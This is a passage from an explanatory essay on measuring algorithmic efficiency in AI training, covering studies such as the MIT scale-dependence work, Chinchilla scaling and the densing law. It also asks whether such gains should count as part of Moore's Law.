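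Ho's best guess is higher, at about 10× a year with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, partly because he tries to include training that the other estimates mostly miss. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer model's training about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Better data may explain part of this gain, and larger training runs may explain another part if some methods save more compute at larger scales, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues.

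### Training after pre-training

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and, in reasoning models, to work through a problem in steps before answering. This stage has become a much larger part of the work. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An estimate that leaves out post-training methods excludes the source of such a gain, and if it compares the two models directly, the gain may be wrongly attributed to pre-training.

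The gains from post-training seem to be large. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that early reasoning models were about 10 times as efficient as ordinary ones on tests of science and mathematics, which would make reasoning as big an advance as the Transformer on some benchmarks. This estimate covers a single advance and does not show how often such advances happen. Anthropic has given an informal rate of 3× a year for post-training, without explaining how it got the number. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year" (quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026).

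Estimating a post-training trend by either method would require knowing how much compute each model used in post-training, and companies rarely publish that.

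## Does algorithmic progress follow a steady trend of its own, as transistor counts did?

The compute needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen quickly for more than a decade. But experiments suggest that most of the fall came from two changes that save more compute in larger training runs, so the measured rate of progress depends partly on how fast AI companies increase their compute. Some older kinds of software have improved more steadily.

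Transistor counts were easy to extrapolate for several reasons. Anyone can read a chip's transistor count from its specifications, and the count doesn't depend on what the chip is used for. The counts on the most complex chips rose in fairly small steps. For decades, smaller transistors made nearly every program faster. When progress became harder, the industry put more researchers on the problem. Each of these advantages applies less clearly to algorithmic efficiency.

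### A gain that depends on compute

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise under an old method to match a new one. Most studies treat it as a single number. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it instead as a function of compute. If a run with the old method uses C FLOP, the new method reaches the same performance with:

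C ÷ f(C)

If f(10¹⁸) = 5, for example, the new method needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match an old run of 10¹⁸ FLOP. A researcher can measure f on a small model and use that value for a large one if f is constant, but if f grows with C, the method gives a larger efficiency gain in larger runs and no single number describes it.

### Small changes to small models

Gundlach and colleagues ran an ablation study on a Transformer of 3.6 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

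Most components made little difference. A modern optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) saved a factor of 1.67 over a simpler one. A better way to rescale the signals between layers saved a factor of 1.87, and a better way to encode word positions saved a factor of 1.44. Changing how the learning rate fell during training saved less than 5%.

The changes also saved less together than their separate savings implied. Counting the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory), an earlier network design that reads text one token at a time, the separate savings multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55× and the measured total was 1.33×. One suggested explanation is that an old part performs worse in a modern network than in its original one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car.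 If so, ablations exaggerate what each part contributed.

They then included estimates from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of the network to process each token, 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76×. Ho and colleagues had inferred about 22,000× from the scores of published models, roughly 290 times as much.

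Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already suggested that some inventions help only in large training runs. They tested several on two small language models, with about 50 million and about 110 million weights. A figure below 1 means the invention made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
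| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Attention is the Transformer's mechanism for relating each token to the others, and the last two rows are more efficient versions of it. Sanderson and colleagues call these "compute-dependent" because they did better in the larger model, and they call layer normalization and rotary encoding "compute-independent" because they helped at both sizes. The evidence for this division is thin. The more efficient forms of attention never beat the unmodified model, and the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The runs also stopped long before the models had finished learning. The experiment does show that a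 gain measured at one model size can be a poor estimate of the gain at another.

### Transformers pull away from older networks

To see whether a larger scale could close the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million. For each design they fitted this curve:

loss − 1.9 = A ÷ C^α

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute cut the avoidable loss by 19% in the Transformer and 14% in the LSTM. To keep up with a Transformer that gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 24 times as much, so the ratio of the compute they need to reach the same loss grows about 2.4-fold.

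In their own experiments, the Transformer's efficiency gain was larger at lower loss, rising from 7.9× at a fairly high loss to 29× at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, the gain was about 77×. Sanderson and colleagues got 20–50× from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one with 2017-style components had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the later refinements saved about the same share of compute at every size tested.

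The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most extra compute into larger models. Under that advice, called Kaplan scaling after its lead author, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that weights and data should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. The saving from Chinchilla scaling grows with compute, even with no further invention. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, it is a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴.

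The table shows the reconstructed gain over an LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for compute budgets in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930×. The share that depends on scale has changed much less, from 88% in the latest version to close to 90% in the abstract and 91% in a version that extrapolated to 2025, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper.

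The total gain of 3,360× works out to about 2.1× a year since 2012, compared with the 2.8× a year implied by Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000×. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20×, which is less than the 32× that Moore's Law would give in ten years.

### How far the extrapolation can go

The reconstruction relies on very small experiments. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents can therefore greatly change the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total,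 so that finding is more certain than the total itself.

The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Scale can't explain all the progress either. Epoch AI notes that models have improved over the past year or so without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily.

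A newer experiment supports the emphasis on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. These gains also fell well short of multiplying, which would have given 44×. The 2025 recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by only about 15×, or 1.57× a year.

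Their yearly rate is a bit faster than Moore's Law and much slower than the usual estimates for AI. They suggest that some recipe improvements show their value only in larger runs, where careful data filtering might matter less.

### How one invention can look like a steady trend

Suppose someone invents method B, which needs half as much compute as the older method A for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP. The factor by which B reduces compute doubles whenever the run gets ten times larger. The largest runs grow tenfold every two years, and nobody invents anything else.

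| Year | Largest run | Gain over method A | Gain over method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 2× | 1× |
| 2 | 10²¹ FLOP | 4× | 1× |
| 4 | 10²² FLOP | 8× | 1× |
| 6 | 10²³ FLOP | 16× | 1× |

Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two years when measured against A, as in Moore's Law, but does not improve when measured against B. If budgets grew twice as fast, the doubling time against A would drop to one year, and if budgets stopped growing, efficiency against A would stop improving. For a university that still trained at 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain would stay at 2×.

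Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern with their own estimates. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with growing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at 2×. The measured gain over LSTMs could therefore keep growing for years even if no one improved on the method already in use.

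Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2017, although nothing as important as the Transformer has replaced it. This may be because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, which would let it keep producing measured gains long after its invention.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the MIT results to separate the two effects. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms improved 21,400-fold along the actual path of growing compute, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, they improved 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

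However, the gain from mixture-of-experts may not be constant. Forethought cites two studies that each found it grows with compute. One estimated a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the studies are right, there has been some progress relative to ordinary Transformers, but even more of it depends on scale.

### When labs choose their compute

Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that Ho and colleagues' estimates can also be biased because their formula ignores differences between labs' methods. According to the note, labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing in small experiments how good their methods are, so those choices depend on the differences that the formula ignores.

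The formula measures the value of better methods as the amount of extra data that would have lowered the loss equally. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, some of the effect of their methods will be counted as an effect of data, and progress in methods will look too slow. But a lab with excellent methods might lead without using much data, in which case the fit will underestimate the value of data and progress will look too fast.

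Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and years. With a true rate of 45% a year, the formula gave 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously because they depend on his assumption about how much the labs differ.

The claim that progress could be nine times slower comes from a separate comparison. In controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed, the exponent for how loss falls with data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to estimate the yearly gain in data efficiency, so using 0.37 instead would make the growth rate about nine times smaller and reduce a gain of 2.5× a year to about 1.1×.

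Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two results could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the language models in their data. Still, the dispute shows that people can't simply count algorithmic efficiency as they can transistors. Whitfill proposes experiments that vary methods and compute separately, as the MIT group did at a small scale.

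### Solvers improved steadily for decades

Mixed-integer programming solvers are the best example of a long, regular trend in algorithms. These programs find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send on each route. Companies have paid for better solvers for decades, and anyone can run an old and a new release on the same computer.

Hernandez and Brown extended a comparison by Robert Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi. Bixby had tested successive solver releases on 1,892 practical problems with the hardware held fixed. The software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of roughly 700,000-fold, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar figure of 780,000-fold for 1991–2015, also excluding gains from faster machines.

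Bixby had a commercial reason to show fast progress, and Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field that had progressed faster. But he stopped each attempt after 30,000 seconds, which made the early solvers look better than they were. The smoothness comes partly from combining many problems, since a jump on one of them hardly affects the total. It also comes from how solvers improved. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the gains came from decades of small improvements to many parts, and no single technique explains them. This pattern is closer to the history of the transistor than to the MIT group's account of language models.

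In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace found fast improvement in many of the areas she examined, with gains from algorithms 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth "on the scale of years". She suggested treating her results as optimistic, because people notice problems where progress is fast, and problems with good measures may improve faster than others. According to a summary by the research project AI Impacts, other optimization problems had improved less consistently.

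Hernandez and Brown suggested in 2020 that there might be an algorithmic Moore's Law for optimization problems that attract heavy investment, including AI. They thought it would be hard to measure because AI researchers keep moving on to new problems, whereas solvers kept getting faster at the same kind of problem.

### Textbook algorithms improve in jumps

The solvers are not typical of algorithms in general. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms considered important in textbooks. Each family gives exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an improvement only when a new algorithm made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem.

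Nearly half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, too few to draw a trend line through. Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, rare steps with the smooth gains in hardware.

The results also depended on the size of the problem:

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement |
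|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. A good sorting method does about 100 times less work than comparing every item with every other when the list has a thousand items, and about 50,000 times less when it has a million. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale, but nobody can derive that growth from theory, so researchers have to estimate it from training runs.

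### The densing law

Other researchers have looked for a regular trend in model size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of weights a reference family of models would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. If a model with 2 billion weights performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

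"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of weights a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. Across 29 open models, tested on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion weights, released in February 2024, matched one with 7 billion weights from four months earlier. The paper presents this trend alongside Moore's Law, since better chips and models that need fewer weights would both let a phone run a more capable model each year.

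The evidence covers a much shorter period than Moore's Law does, and the rate was not constant. Xiao and colleagues found that it rose by 50% after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and they note that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. Density is also a poor measure of the compute used in training. Xiao and colleagues give every reference model a trillion tokens of training data, so a developer can raise a small model's density by training it on more tokens, which uses more compute.

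The trend also fails for some abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on factual questions. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, the scores of models of a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. They rose by less than 2, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The proposed explanation is that models can now reason better with fewer weights, but each fact still takes up space in the weights. Smaller transistors helped almost any program, whereas better training methods help some abilities much more than others.

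### Paying for a steady rate

Moore's Law also depended on growing research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whom Hernandez and Brown quote, estimated in 2017 that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Keeping that pace meant increasing research effort by about 7% a year.

Algorithmic progress has also relied on growing effort, and its inputs have grown much faster than those behind Moore's Law. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, or about 34% a year, and Hernandez and Brown thought this had probably been important for sustaining the pace of algorithmic progress. The comparison is rough because it sets dollars against numbers of researchers. The compute used to train notable models has grown even faster, at about 4.1× a year.

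Both trends needed rapidly growing inputs to produce steady gains. But a chipmaker that slowed its research kept the full benefit of the transistors it already had, at any size of chip. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a lab that stopped increasing its compute would keep its current efficiency but lose most of the further gains expected from past trends.

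## Should algorithmic efficiency gains count as part of Moore's Law?

Algorithmic efficiency gains probably shouldn't count as part of Moore's Law. A better training method reduces the number of FLOP needed for a given result. It doesn't put more transistors on a chip or let a dollar buy more FLOP, so it belongs to Moore's Law only if the law is about the cost of results. Some people talk as if it is, but explicit arguments for that reading are hard to find.

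### Transistors, computation and results

What a dollar of training buys is a product of three factors:

results per dollar = transistors per dollar × FLOP per transistor × results per FLOP

Here, a "result" is a model trained to a fixed score, and FLOP per transistor is the number of floating-point operations a chip performs over its life divided by its number of transistors.

In the narrow sense, Moore's Law is a regular doubling of the number of components or transistors on a chip. Moore reasoned from the cost of each component, so this sense is closest to transistors per dollar. In the middle sense, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles regularly, so gains in FLOP per transistor also count. More efficient training algorithms reach the same result with fewer FLOP, so they count only in the wide sense, in which the cost of a given result halves at regular intervals.

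The doubling time depends heavily on what is counted. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, transistor counts rose 13.6-fold, doubling about every 29 months. Performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, doubling about every 21 months. If the FLOP needed for a fixed result also halved every 8.4 months, the median estimate by Ho and colleagues, the cost of that result halved about every 6 months. Even if the FLOP needed halved only every 18 months, the slowest of the recent estimates, the cost halved in a little under 10 months.

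### Who uses the name in which way

Chip specialists mostly use the narrow sense, though they don't all count the same thing. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes the law as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years, and Koomey tests it by the same count. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) prefers density, because a company can raise the count by putting several dies in one package. Zhang thought the doubling time for density had passed three years. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* brings back Moore's condition that each transistor should cost as little as possible. Transistor counts have kept up, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, so by this definition the law looks stagnant.

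The middle sense is common in writing about AI chips and prices. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes Moore's Law as the observation that performance should double every two years as chips get smaller and faster. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language model prices, starts from transistor density and infers that the price of equivalent computing performance should halve about every two years. This follows only if the cost of silicon per unit of area and the work done per transistor both stay constant, and both have changed in recent years.

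The wide sense of Moore's Law appears mainly in loose comparisons. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a company conference that "just like Moore's Law" AI performance had been doubling every 18 months, and that it was now doubling about every six. That figure combines the effects of chips, algorithms and bigger budgets. In an earlier speech, reported in CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024), he attributed a six-month doubling to AI scaling laws and also credited model architecture and data. But a scaling law predicts performance from compute, not from time, so the six months must reflect how fast companies add compute or improve their methods. Nadella was drawing a comparison in both speeches and did not claim that better algorithms are part of Moore's Law.

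### Reasons to include algorithms

Nobody prominent has set out the case for inclusion, so it has to be inferred from how people use the name. The simplest argument is that the name already covers much more than Moore meant. For decades, people have applied it to processor speed and the price of computing, which depend on design as well as on transistors. Zhang recalls that, before about 2000, each generation of processors roughly doubled in performance. Faster clocks contributed a factor of 1.4, and better processor designs contributed another 1.41, in line with Pollack's rule that performance grows with the square root of the number of transistors. If the law includes gains from processor design, excluding gains from better AI algorithms can seem arbitrary.

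However, designers needed twice as many transistors to get the 1.41-fold performance gain under Pollack's rule, while a better training method works on chips that a lab bought years ago. Tuomi thinks the law became popular partly because it "allowed great flexibility in interpretation" and let people choose which evidence to cite. Stretching the name further would add to that flexibility. People who can switch from transistors to prices, and from prices to results, whenever one of them stalls will never have to admit that the law has failed.

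Moore's own accounting offers better support for including algorithmic gains. In 1975 he credited about two-fifths of the past doublings to "cleverness", which required neither smaller features nor larger chips. Better algorithms also get more from the same silicon. But Moore measured cleverness in components per chip, and a better training method doesn't add components the way a more compact layout does. Because he estimated cleverness separately from the other factors, he could see that it was running out and halve his forecast rate. If algorithmic gains resemble cleverness, his example is a reason to track them separately.

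A third argument is that buyers care about results. A lab can cut its training bill to a quarter either with chips that offer four times the price-performance or with a method that needs a quarter of the FLOP. Hernandez and Brown accept that dollars are the unit institutions generally care about. Similarly, Tuomi notes that the aim in Moore's 1965 article is to minimize the total cost of making a particular system function.

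For a lab buying compute, algorithmic gains and cheaper chips have different benefits. A method that needs a quarter of the FLOP finishes in about a quarter of the time on the same machines and uses about a quarter of the electricity. A chip with four times the price-performance might cost less but be no faster and use just as much electricity. However, the lab can also use the cheaper chips for other work, which the new method may not help.

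The cost of a result can also fall for reasons unrelated to technology. Hernandez and Brown list competition among cloud providers as one reason training costs fell so quickly in the DAWNBench contest. If Moore's Law were about the cost of results, price cuts from such competition would count as progress under it.

The strongest argument for counting algorithmic gains is that companies now design chips and algorithms together, so nobody can cleanly separate the two. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told TechCrunch his company could build "the architecture, the chip, the system, the libraries, and the algorithms" at once. He credited this with making Nvidia's newest system more than 30 times as fast as its predecessor at running AI models. Leiserson and colleagues also expect future gains to need simultaneous changes in hardware and software, and think such changes are easiest when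 a single company controls both.

Designing chips and training methods together makes it hard to divide the credit between them. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers quickly is of little use for training until someone finds a way to train with 8-bit numbers, and the training method saves little until such a chip exists. But a gain that depends on both is not evidence that one is part of the other. Huang himself concluded that a company that designs them together can "move faster than Moore's Law", so he was treating the law as something his company beats by adding software.

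### Reasons to keep them separate

If somebody improves a training method and a lab uses it to train the same model on the same chips, the chips still have as many transistors, cost the same, and do as many FLOP per second. The efficiency gain therefore doesn't count as part of Moore's Law in the narrow or middle sense. The only remaining question is whether the wide sense is useful.

Its main drawback is double counting. Dario Amodei and Hernandez had estimated in 2018 that the compute in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by their own estimate of a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They also divided the 300,000 into a part due to Moore's Law and a part due to higher spending and using more chips at once. At one doubling every two years, the breakdown looks like this:

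| Source of growth, 2012–2018 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | 8× | 3.0 |
| More spending and more chips at once | 37,500× | 15.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 25× | 4.6 |
| Effective compute | 7.5 million× | 22.8 |

If the Moore's Law row already included algorithms, the 25× would be counted twice in the product. Hernandez and Brown also said they were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more to effective compute over the period. That question is reasonable, and no one could ask it if both gains were combined under one name and one number.

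People often say that AI is improving "faster than Moore's Law", but this is weaker evidence than it seems that AI progress and Moore's Law are different things. Speakers often use the law as a yardstick for speed, meaning a doubling every two years. Erdil and Besiroglu describe algorithmic advances in computer vision as more than twice as fast as the rate usually associated with the law, and Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, reports that AI prices are falling faster than Moore's Law. Transistor counts themselves could beat that rate for a few years and still be part of Moore's Law. Hernandez and Brown provide better evidence because they multiply efficiency gains by Moore's Law gains, which requires the two to be separate.

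Another reason is that the two trends have different causes and limits. Leiserson and colleagues divide computing into a "Bottom", which is semiconductor technology, and a "Top", which is software, algorithms and hardware architecture. They associate Moore's Law with the Bottom, where little room remains, and expect most future gains to come from the Top. *Modular Chiplet Opportunities for HPC* (Shalf, 2024) reprints their one-page summary, in which they predict that gains at the Top will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Their example of algorithmic progress is the maximum-flow problem, which involves calculating how much traffic a network can carry between two points. Since the late 1970s, better algorithms have sped up this calculation nearly as much as faster hardware has.

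Some gains at the Top come from removing waste. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* describes programmers who adapt existing code to a new task instead of writing a custom program. If each layer of adaptation is 80% as efficient as custom code, twenty layers make the program nearly 90 times slower, since 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115. Rewriting the program would recover that factor only once, unlike a doubling that repeats every two years.

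But Leiserson and colleagues also put hardware architecture, including chips specialised for AI, at the Top. By their division, most of the past decade's gain in AI chips' performance per dollar also falls outside Moore's Law. Their paper therefore supports the narrow sense, and someone who prefers the middle sense can't cite it to exclude only algorithms.

The causes may also be less separate than this division suggests. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias proposes that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that researchers can't test most of them until hardware improves. This leads to a testable prediction. Since chips have kept gaining parallel power while their speed at running steps one after another has stalled, algorithms that run in parallel should keep improving and others should improve more slowly. Neural networks fit this well, because training them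 is highly parallel and their methods have improved quickly. The Transformer's advantage over older networks also grows with compute. If the proposal is right, a slowdown in chips would eventually slow algorithms too. But many things, such as weather forecasts, depend on chips without being part of Moore's Law, and studying how algorithms depend on chips requires measuring the two trends separately first.

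Hernandez and Brown point out that Moore's Law is also more general than algorithmic progress. Denser chips helped nearly every program for decades, while a training method helps only certain models and sometimes only large runs. Supporters of inclusion can fairly reply that recent AI chips are not general either, since much of their extra speed is in matrix multiplication. This makes the middle sense of Moore's Law less general than it used to be, but it doesn't make algorithms more general.

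The distinction matters for governments that might agree to limit AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives separate rates of about 1.3× a year for growth in the computation a dollar buys and about 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency. Over three years, these compound to 2.2× and 27×. A country allowed a fixed stock of chips could then train models that would have needed 27 times as many chips at the start, and cheaper chips would make no difference to it. A group with a fixed budget and no limit on chips could train models that would have cost about 59 times as much at the start, the product of the two gains. An inspector who knew only the combined rate of 3.9× a year could not work out the 27× gain, which is the one that matters for a limit on chips.

 

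### An algorithmic Moore's Law

One can also keep the trends separate and use only the name, as Hernandez and Brown did when they suggested that there might be an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's Law for problems that attract heavy investment. The objections above don't apply to their suggestion because it makes no claim about components. It depends on whether algorithmic progress is regular enough to justify the comparison.

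Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, develops the analogy furthest. Lu argues that Moore's Law mattered more as a shared expectation that helped the chip industry organise its investment than as a prediction, and that AI needs something similar because compute has diminishing returns. Lu starts from a scaling law in which avoidable loss (the part of a model's error that more compute can remove) is proportional to compute^(−0.063). By this formula, if a developer spends the same amount of energy on training every year for ten years, avoidable loss falls by 14% if efficiency never improves, by 25% if it doubles every two years, and by 31% if it doubles every 16 months.

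So developers who want steady progress without ever-larger energy budgets need efficiency to keep doubling, which gives them a reason to look for gains but doesn't guarantee they will find them. Lu acknowledges that AI has no agreed pace, and converts three trends into doublings per year to show how far apart they are. Moore's Law gives 0.5, the AlexNet study by Hernandez and Brown gives 0.75, and a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model of GPT-3.5's ability, over about two years, gives 4.1. Lu warns that the last two measure different things. The AlexNet figure also fits the formula poorly, because the formula is about how much compute a joule delivers, whereas Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute a result needs.

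AI companies and evaluators use the analogy more freely. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's Law, which he described as a doubling every 18 months (about 1.6× a year). His example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At tenfold a year, the price would have fallen only about 20-fold.

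Altman's comparison also includes Moore's Law, in the price sense, on both sides, because the price of using a model falls partly as chips get cheaper. Profit margins affect that price too, and the comparison does not cover the cost of training. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of token prices, starts from the hypothesis that prices fall regularly only for cheap and mid-priced models, while those of flagship models move in waves.

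In March 2025, the evaluation group METR announced "a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'" after finding that the length of tasks AI systems could complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, was doubling about every seven months. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, a popular account updated in March 2026, gives the same rate and describes growth from 30-second coding tasks when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 to tasks of over fourteen hours. That is almost eleven doublings in about 40 months, or one in a little under four months, so recent growth has been much faster than the seven-month rate.

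The four uses have a name in common and little else:

| Who draws the comparison | What changes | Stated pace | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | FLOP needed for a fixed score | Halves every 16 months | The score they chose |
| Altman | Price of using a given level of AI | Falls tenfold a year | Chip prices and profit margins |
| METR | Length of tasks that AI completes | Doubles every 7 months | Training budgets |
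| Nadella | AI "performance" | Doubles every 6 months | Chips, budgets and data |

Only the trend that Hernandez and Brown measured is about algorithmic efficiency. METR's trend could continue for years without any efficiency gains if companies spent enough on larger training runs.

An essay on Edge.org argues for retiring Moore's Law as an analogy. Its example is the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from $3 billion in 2000 to about $1,000 in 2013 and which people like to compare to Moore's Law. The essay objects that such comparisons create an "illusion of predictability". Some exponential trends do last for decades, so the objection doesn't hold for all of them. But it is a fair warning about the name, which suggests fifty years of evidence even when a trend has only a few years of it.

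### Hard cases

Most improvements are easy to classify, but some are not. The table shows how seven of them affect the number of components per chip, the computation a dollar buys and the FLOP needed for a fixed result.

| Change | Components per chip | Computation per dollar | FLOP needed | Narrowest sense that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors (a process shrink) | Up | Up, unless wafer prices rise as fast | Same | Narrow |
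| Several dies in one package | Same per die, up per package | Slightly up, from less waste | Same | Disputed |
| Lower-precision numbers | About the same | Up | Same or slightly up | Middle |
| Hardware support for sparsity | About the same | Up, if skipped operations count | Down, if they don't | Middle or wide |
| Faster GPU kernels | Same | Up in practice, same on paper | Same | Middle |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Same | Same or slightly down | Down | Wide |
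| Chinchilla rebalancing | Same | Same | Down | Wide |

A process shrink is the standard example of Moore's Law, but reported wafer prices for 2 nm chips suggest that a shrink does not always lower the cost per transistor.

Whether several dies can be counted together depends on the definition of a chip. Zhang thinks that doing so inflates the transistor count. Moore's article partly supports Zhang because it presents systems built from smaller, separately packaged functions as an alternative to putting more components on one chip. The comparison is inexact because the dies in a product such as Nvidia's Blackwell share a package and work as one processor.

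Leiserson and colleagues, Lu, and Hernandez and Brown all treat gains from lower-precision numbers as separate from transistor progress. Leiserson and colleagues count them as a way of specialising hardware, and Lu gives number formats their own factor, separate from silicon. Hernandez and Brown say that their measure of algorithmic progress excludes these gains. A FLOP count doesn't capture them either, though rounding can increase the number of FLOP needed. If numbers half as long double a chip's speed but the model needs 10% more training steps to reach the same score, the FLOP needed rise by 10% and the cost falls by 45% instead of 50%.

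People can mistakenly count a gain from sparsity twice. Suppose a calculation takes 100 FLOP, half of which are multiplications by zero that the chip can skip. Skipping them can be described as making the chip twice as fast, because it does 100 FLOP in half the time, or as making the algorithm twice as efficient, because the calculation now needs only 50 FLOP. Someone who combines the chip's advertised speed from the first description with the FLOP count from the second will calculate a fourfold gain when the real gain is twofold.

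Lu proposes a rule that avoids this. It fixes the amount of work at what a plain reference version of the model would need, with every connection active and every number equally precise, and calls this logical compute. Then:

energy used = logical compute ÷ efficiency

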